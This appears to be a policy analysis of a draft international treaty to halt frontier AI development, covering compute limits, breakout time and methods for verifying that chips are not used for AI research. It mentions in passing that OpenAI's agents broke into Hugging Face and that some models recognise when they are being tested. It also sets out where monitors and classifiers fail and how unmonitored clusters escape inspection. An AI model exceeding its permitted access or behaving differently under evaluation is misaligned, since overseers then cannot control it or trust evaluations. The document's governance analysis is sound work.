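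The row for a third of the historical rate comes from a guess in MIRI's November post about what would happen if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI. The guess assumes people still do most of the research. If agents could replace some of the missing researchers, progress would slow less.

Still, Scher and colleagues consider 10²⁴ FLOP safe with 2025 methods. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 16 H100s about 200 years, or 22 years with a ninefold gain. Hidden chips could make such a run much faster. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the inspectors at first. If a state gathered 10,000 of them in one place, it could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 117 days, or 13 days with a ninefold gain. Chips scattered over hundreds of small sites would be far less useful, unless someone found a good way to train across them.

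Small clusters could also retrain existing open models, which have already been through very large training runs. Sixteen H100s could legally retrain one for about a week without reporting it, and would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in 73 days. If agents found a post-training method nine times as efficient, the same cluster could do in that unreported week what now takes about 66 days. The limits on further training may therefore become inadequate sooner than the limits on new models.

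### The August 2025 judgement on inference

The draft lets facilities keep running existing models. In an August 2025 talk, Scher said that inference and small experiments were acceptable because, as far as he knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. If someone had, he said, an agreement would have to set different limits.

Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. Training involves heavy traffic between chips. An agent that designs a training method uses the chips much as one that writes accounting software does, so inspectors would have to read the text to tell them apart. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because the AI systems of August 2025 "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer.

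In November 2025, MIRI still thought that AI systems weren't good enough to drive progress, but it warned that this could soon change and gave that as one of the main reasons to reach an agreement early. In June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. Barnett, Scher's co-author on the draft, gave a similar warning in *The Closing Window*. Yet Scher's June paper still assumes that companies such as OpenAI could keep serving existing models.

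In the conference version of the draft, published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues repeat the original's claim, calling the proposal "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today", but warn that more capable AI could weaken it. They probably finished the text well before July, so it isn't good evidence of what they thought when it was published.

Agents working alone still do poorly at open-ended research. But they seem to contribute a lot when they work for skilled researchers, judging by METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

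The August 2025 judgement therefore no longer seems safe to rely on when skilled researchers direct the agents, though it may still hold for agents working on their own. METR's estimate comes from a company with abundant compute for experiments, so the same researchers and agents would probably achieve less in a facility where they had to hide every experiment.

Criminal penalties could keep most skilled people away from this work. Scher expects them to cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. But a government that ran a secret project would shield its own researchers from prosecution and would also have access to the agents. In another post of November 2025, MIRI warns that a state outside the coalition might train a more capable model than any member has, which would make inference more dangerous.

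By the draft's own reasoning, these changes call for stricter rules. Scher and colleagues write that AI able to automate a substantial part of AI development would require controls on inference as well as training, and that such controls would be more invasive. Under Article VII, if the technical body can't be confident that chips aren't being used for anything prohibited, operators have to switch them off, and inspectors verify that they stay off. Since the treaty's prohibitions cover some research, this rule could apply to inference that nobody can check. However, either the United States or China could veto its use, and both would lose a lot of inference capacity if it were applied.

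### Destroying, switching off or using surplus chips

AI companies now use many of their chips for training and experiments. An agreement that stopped large training runs would free much of this capacity. If the companies moved all of it to inference, they could run more agents than before.

The alternatives are to destroy the surplus chips or switch them off. A central consideration is breakout time, the time a state would need to build a superintelligence after abandoning the agreement.

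| Choice | Breakout time | Benefits lost | Supply of research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the chips and the factories that make them | Perhaps a decade or more, if methods don't improve | Everything the chips could have done | Only what the remaining small clusters can run |
| Switch the chips off under inspection | Time to restart them, plus the training run | Everything, until they are back on | The same, until they are back on |
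| Use them for inference | The training run | Little, apart from better models | Large, unless inspectors can detect research |

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. If it took 10²⁷ FLOP with current methods, a run at a facility with 100,000 H100s would last 117 days under the draft's assumptions about speed, and other states would have that long to notice and stop it. If research agents had already made methods nine times as efficient, the run would take 13 days.

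Switching the chips off adds only the time needed to restart them, probably days or weeks. The main benefit is that the chips can't run research agents while they are off, which makes a ninefold gain less likely. It is also easy to verify, since inspectors only have to confirm that the chips aren't drawing power. MIRI describes it as technically straightforward but costly, because the chips can't be used for anything.

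Destroying chips and factories gives by far the longest breakout time, but that time also depends on the research ban. If efficiency tripled every year, methods would be 59,000 times as efficient after ten years, and 16 H100s could then do the work of a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 12 days. If progress were a third as fast, they would need about 51 years. These figures assume that gains are the same at every scale, which is doubtful, but they show that destroying the chips wouldn't provide lasting protection if research continued at its old pace.

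Neither destroying hardware nor powering it off would remove every research agent. With an open model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, 16 H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could produce about 8,000 tokens a second, enough for 160 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. Such groups would be far smaller than the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform, but there could be many of them, and the draft would let them operate without monitoring.

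Scher and colleagues argue for keeping the chips partly on political grounds. States that accepted inspections could continue to use their AI systems, which gives them a reason to join. Scher and colleagues also think inspectors can track chips and verify their use well enough that a longer breakout time isn't clearly worth the loss of all AI chips. They would back up inspections with the threat of sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on the facilities of a state that broke the rules.

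Permitted use may also make smuggling less attractive. A commenter on LessWrong worried that a halt would leave large numbers of useless GPUs that drug cartels could acquire for a secret project. MIRI answered that the chips wouldn't be useless, because running today's models would remain legal and owners would still have a market for them. This answer depends on permitting inference, so guarding idle chips would become more important if an agreement switched most of them off.

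One argument for destroying the chips is that a state could break its promise to stop. The draft requires a state that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its clusters, but a state determined to build a superintelligence might refuse. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk without destroying all the chips, for example by installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or by putting important facilities in third countries, which could seize them.

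The case for keeping chips in use also depends on inspection methods that work. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped. If he is right, Article VII would at first require operators to switch off many chips. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into the chips to take another two to five years to develop. Fitting it to existing chips might then take one to two more years, if inspectors already know where the chips are. Less secure versions might be ready within months.

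Switching off surplus chips until inspection methods work seems a better compromise than destroying them or moving them all to inference. The remaining chips could continue to serve ordinary users, so the public would lose little. Fewer research agents would run while inspectors learned to recognise their work, and operators could restart the surplus chips if the methods proved reliable. But if the methods took several years to develop, the owners would lose much of the chips' useful life. The breakout time would also remain short. If a sudden breakout is the main danger, only destruction or a remote switch that the owner can't disable would help much.

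### The case against a research ban

Opponents of a research ban can accept the arithmetic and still think a ban would be worse than the risk. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. If companies crossed one, policy would encourage them to move compute and staff towards inference, new applications and research that makes further automation safer. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

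In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer this to broader restrictions because they aren't sure that deliberately slowing AI is worth the disadvantages. They also worry that governments would regulate badly. For instance, a new regulator might concentrate power in a few companies. They want to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and favour measures that would have few downsides if the feared acceleration never happens.

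These are good reasons not to create a large system of controls for a small risk. Scher and colleagues start from a higher estimate of the risk. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a ban, and they would accept considerable sacrifices to avoid extinction. People who put the risk much lower will reasonably reject the ban, whatever they think about research agents.

Another objection is that states shouldn't ban what they can't detect. A columnist in The New Indian Express (*Who gets to set AI's speed?*) points out that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where they were hard to detect from a distance. A similar AI agreement would limit large clusters and training runs but not research. It would be easier to verify, but at the rate of progress Scher and colleagues estimate, the size at which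 a cluster becomes dangerous would fall by two-thirds every year.

The 1963 test ban treaty was useful even though underground tests continued, and a research ban could likewise be useful without stopping all research. If algorithmic progress slowed to a third of its historical rate, then after two years the 16-chip cluster would need almost a year to train a model that matches a 10²⁴ FLOP model, instead of 81 days at the full rate. Partial compliance would have a drawback, though, because law-abiding researchers would stop while secret projects continued and might catch up with them.

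Compute that companies move from experiments to inference under IFP's proposal can run research agents as easily as it can serve customers. If nobody can tell these uses apart, a policy meant to slow automated research could increase the number of research agents, though they would have less compute for testing their ideas.

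## Checking whether permitted inference is being used for AI research

Scher's June 2026 paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, looks at how inspectors might tell such uses of chips apart. Scher uses "restricted research" only for banned research, meaning work that makes AI more capable or that would weaken the inspections, such as better methods for training across many sites. MIRI's draft treaty also uses the term for research that states would only monitor. Scher leaves open where the boundary should lie, which makes the paper useful for many possible agreements. However, nobody can fully judge the checks until they decide what the checks should find.

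Scher has three kinds of violator in mind: a secret state project with hidden data centres, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics working without permission. He lists 28 methods in four groups and sorts each group by priority:

| Purpose | Methods | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Code review by AI | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
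| Checking declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Allowing only approved models |
| Limiting the spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of models that can automate AI research | Keeping today's algorithms and data secret |

The order is an informal judgement that weighs each method's effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the technical work still needed. Scher gives no confidence level for any method, and he is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help most against secret projects, and he prefers automated review of code and inference for known organisations.

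### Checks on people

Inspectors could interview researchers about what they have worked on since the ban took effect, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. Inspectors could also work permanently inside the most important companies, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty, which covers verifying the research restrictions, relies largely on checks of this kind.

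Whistleblowers need a secure channel and a reason to use it. Scher's model for rewarding them is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone inside a secret state project, an offer of asylum for their whole family might matter more than money.

Inspectors can use these checks to tell a research agent from a coding assistant, because the person who gave the agent its goal knows what the work was for. In autoresearch, for example, a human writes the page of instructions. Inspectors would also have fairly few people to talk to. Scher thinks tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, although his estimates range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is counted.

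The main weakness is that people may lie or stay silent, and the chance that somebody talks depends on how many people know. If each member of a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a report that year is almost certain with 500 members but only about 18% likely with ten. Research agents make small projects more productive, so they reduce the number of people who need to know.

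### When AI does the research

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that few people can currently advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. If AI systems can do the research, the programme no longer needs those people, and restrictions aimed at human researchers become "far less effective". Scher similarly argues that a project needs both experts and compute until AI can do most of the research, and only compute after that.

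Barnett thinks this change would be almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a company that deleted every copy couldn't prove it to another country. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, even if the model itself is harmless. Once such a model exists, the parties to an agreement would have to monitor inference, including on small clusters that could run the model. He expects this to be far more costly than never training the model, and possibly too difficult. He also sees no reliable way to recognise the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to track companies' progress in automating their research before deciding on any restrictions.

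The argument is strongest for AI that can replace researchers completely. Agents working alone still do badly at open-ended research, as the rejected conference papers showed, so a secret project would need skilled people whom inspectors could find and question. But each of those people can now direct many agents, so interviews will probably become less useful gradually, starting well before full automation.

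Automated research could also be easier to inspect in some ways. Scher notes that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensively monitoring people. An agent writes down most of its work, whereas a human researcher may keep an idea in their head for months. These advantages would help inspectors only where the agents run on chips that the inspectors monitor.

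### Checks on chips

States could add tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors to existing hardware, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The meters would record each chip's energy use, and the monitors how the chips communicate. Both would send inspectors readings that are hard to falsify. The Board notes that neither instrument can show what the chips are computing.

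Limiting bandwidth can still make large training runs impractical while hardly affecting inference. Groups of chips may exchange terabytes after every training step, while an answer to a user takes only kilobytes.

The same limit can't separate research from other uses of inference, because one tight enough to stop research agents would also stop coding assistants. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends about 200 bytes a second, whether it is designing an optimiser or fixing a shop's website. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry the output of about 600,000 such agents.

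Power readings have a similar weakness. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per weight regardless of what the token means, so two agents using the same model at the same speed draw about the same power. Patterns over several hours may reveal more, because an agent that trains small models to test its ideas alternates between inference and training. Software might learn to recognise this alternation, much as cloud companies already detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. But Scher warns that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce from such patterns. Ordinary companies also train small models, and searches for faster kernels involve no training.

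Inspectors can learn more if the operator declares what each chip did, including which model ran and what went in and out. They then pick some of the records at random, repeat those calculations on hardware they trust and compare the results. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that a sample of n records includes at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false record, however many records the facility keeps. The method requires that others be able to repeat the calculations closely. Harack, Trager and colleagues caution in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, that machine-learning calculations may be difficult to repeat exactly.

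A successful rerun proves that the declared model produced the declared output. The rerun matches equally well whether the output came from a research agent or a coding assistant. Rerunning a sample therefore makes the operator's records trustworthy, but someone still has to read them to find out what the work was about.

Another option is to let chips run only approved models. The chip would have to prove which model it is running, and an international body would approve only models that can't do restricted research. To meet that standard, developers might remove certain skills from a model or train it to refuse certain requests. Scher puts the idea last among the checks on chips because none of these techniques is reliable yet and nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability. Digital rights management, which similarly tries to control what people run on their own devices, has a poor record.

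Requiring approved models wouldn't separate research agents from coding assistants either, since the same model can do both jobs. KernelFoundry, AutoTTS and the agents in InnovationEval all used general-purpose models. Approving only weak models would make research agents less useful, but it would also deprive programmers of good assistants. One of Scher's suggestions is that an agreement might limit code to 5% of a future model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. This has the same drawback, and it wouldn't restrict the capable models that companies already have.

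### Checks on content

To see what inference is for, inspectors or their software have to look at the text. In the simplest version, a second model called a classifier reads every prompt, tool use and output, and flags anything that looks like restricted research. A person then reviews the flagged sessions. Many AI companies already run classifiers to detect other prohibited uses, such as help with weapons. Scher expects little difficulty in adding AI research to those uses, but much more in proving to foreign inspectors that the classifier covers all of a company's inference.

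The amount of text to screen is manageable, since Anthropic already screens every action of about 30,000 internal agents. False alarms may be a bigger problem, because forbidden research would be a tiny part of a public AI service's use. Suppose a facility handles a million sessions a day, of which 1,000 involve forbidden research. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about 9% of the flagged sessions would involve forbidden research. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other sessions instead, that share would rise to about 90%.

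Such accuracy may be impossible without a clear definition of the forbidden work. A coding assistant that speeds up the training of a hospital's X-ray model does much the same thing as a research agent that speeds up the training of a language model. Under the draft treaty, the first would probably be legal and the second might not be. It is hard to infer the purpose of a request to make one function faster from the request alone, so the classifier would often need access to the whole project and the user's identity. With that context, it could separate most clear cases. It would still do poorly on kernels and other general improvements, where agents have been most successful.

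At companies with the relevant expertise, inspectors could have an AI review code instead of conversations. It would scan all production and research code, along with experiment logs and documents, and report only whether something breaks the rules. It would flag code for a new training algorithm but pass code for a payroll system, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Inspectors would still need assurance that the review covers every program and that the reviewing model is competent and hasn't been manipulated.

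None of these checks covers inference on chips that nobody monitors. Running a model takes few chips, so Scher would have high confidence in content monitoring only if it covered virtually all relevant clusters. The draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, enough to run more than a hundred agents.

### Reading prompts without revealing them

Prompts contain medical questions, unpublished patents and company code, and government prompts may contain military secrets. A foreign inspector with access to all of this could use it for espionage. More generally, a state has to reveal information to prove that it complies, and revealing it may make the state less secure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff". Scher also warns that governments could use the same monitoring tools at home for political repression or to suppress legitimate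 research.

Harack and colleagues propose a way to check the text without showing it to the inspectors. It relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. It doesn't reveal the data, but if the owner later produces the data, anyone can confirm that they are the same and that nobody has changed them. The check works as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the operator's data centre and then monitor its hardware continuously.
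2. While the chips work, the system makes commitments to the code, the model, the prompts and the outputs. Both sides receive the commitments.
3. The operator sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre, which the two sides have built and guard together.
4. Software in the neutral centre confirms that the data match the commitments. It then runs the inspectors' tests, which could include an AI model that reads the text.
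5. Both sides learn the results, and the neutral centre deletes the data.

The inspectors learn none of the operator's secrets and keep their tests hidden from the operator. The tests use the real text, so they can be far more precise than guesses based on power draw. The operator also keeps control of its chips.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. The first uses "confidential computing", a feature some leading AI chips already have, which protects data during a calculation and can prove which code ran. The second uses verified equipment in the data centre's network to make commitments to everything that passes through. Network equipment doesn't need the most advanced chips, so engineers might design and install it within months, although nobody yet knows how hard or expensive this would be on a large scale. Using both methods would make the evidence harder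 to forge.

The scheme requires someone to turn every rule into software, and a vague ban on research that significantly advances AI is much harder to program than a limit on FLOP. The scheme also can't by itself verify work in which the model uses outside tools such as the internet, because information then enters and leaves the monitored system. Harack and colleagues say this may raise problems that nobody can solve. Research agents and coding assistants use such tools all the time, so the scheme would work best in facilities that cut their models off from the outside world, which would make the models somewhat less useful to ordinary users.

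The scheme also makes it no easier to judge whether text comes from a research agent. It controls who can see the text, but detection is only as good as the classifier inside the neutral centre.

Verification isn't ready for use. Harack and colleagues think rules for computing in data centres can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious work. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many sites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is less confident. It thinks today's confidential computing probably wouldn't withstand every attack a state could mount. Experts' estimates for building verification into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

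### Checks on results

Inspectors could also look for the results of the research instead of observing the research itself. A group that finds a better training method needs a lot of compute to get the full benefit, and under an agreement nearly all large clusters would be in monitored facilities. Anyone who wanted to train a model there would first submit the code. Reviewers, probably helped by AI, would compare it with methods that were public before the ban and refuse permission if they found something new and relevant. They would also have to confirm that the code that runs is the code they approved. The draft treaty's list of approved methods for medium-sized training runs is one version of this idea.

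Scher gives this check the highest priority among those for declared chips. Its major advantage over the others is that reviewers don't need to tell a research agent from a coding assistant, or even from a human, because an unapproved method in the training code is evidence of a violation regardless of who or what discovered the method. Reviewers would also have far fewer cases to examine, since a large facility might run a handful of big training runs in the time it takes to answer billions of prompts.

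Some improvements would be much easier to spot than others. A new objective like SDPO's changes how the model learns, so a reviewer who reads the code should notice it. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule would be harder to spot because it changes only how the chip divides up its work, and many legal programs contain similar rules. Better training data may be harder still to detect, because the code can stay the same. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a developer used, but Scher says these need more work. Even with such proofs, an agreement would need to define which data improvements are forbidden, for example by limiting the amount of AI-written text.

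The check also doesn't affect training in secret data centres or stop a state from collecting better methods to use after it leaves the agreement. Reviewing training code therefore protects the limit on training while the agreement lasts, but does little to lengthen the breakout time.

A second check on results is to test the models themselves. If an agreement has frozen both compute and research, a company's new models should be no better than its old ones. An unexplained gain would suggest that someone has found a better method, but a test score alone couldn't prove it, because researchers can't yet predict precisely how good a model should be given its compute and data, and some recent models can recognise when they're being tested. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate. Inspectors would also need access to the models, which a secret project wouldn't give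 them.

### The request for tools to pace AI

Many of these checks need years of engineering, and staff at the leading AI companies have asked the US government to start the work. In *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), 1,171 employees wrote that their companies "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then outrun people's ability to control it. They want the government to back work with other countries on technical and legal means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 a day later.

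The statement names no particular tools, but methods for verifying what chips are doing would clearly qualify. Signatories explain that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and a joint agreement would be easier to accept if each side could check the others. In their reply to the statement, Fist and colleagues also recommend developing verification technology faster.

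The companies responded favourably. OpenAI said the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had similarly said that society might need time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

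Officials have been more divided. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to coordinate their pace themselves. Later that month, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down after Amodei called for it in an essay. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI* reports his view that the government already has enough power over the companies and that whoever wins in AI wins overall.

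The United States and China nevertheless agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

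Shared testing methods could eventually help each country notice unexplained gains in the other's models. But the plans Bessent described don't include inspecting training code or inference, and even openness about testing has been limited so far. In September, the White House still hadn't published the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
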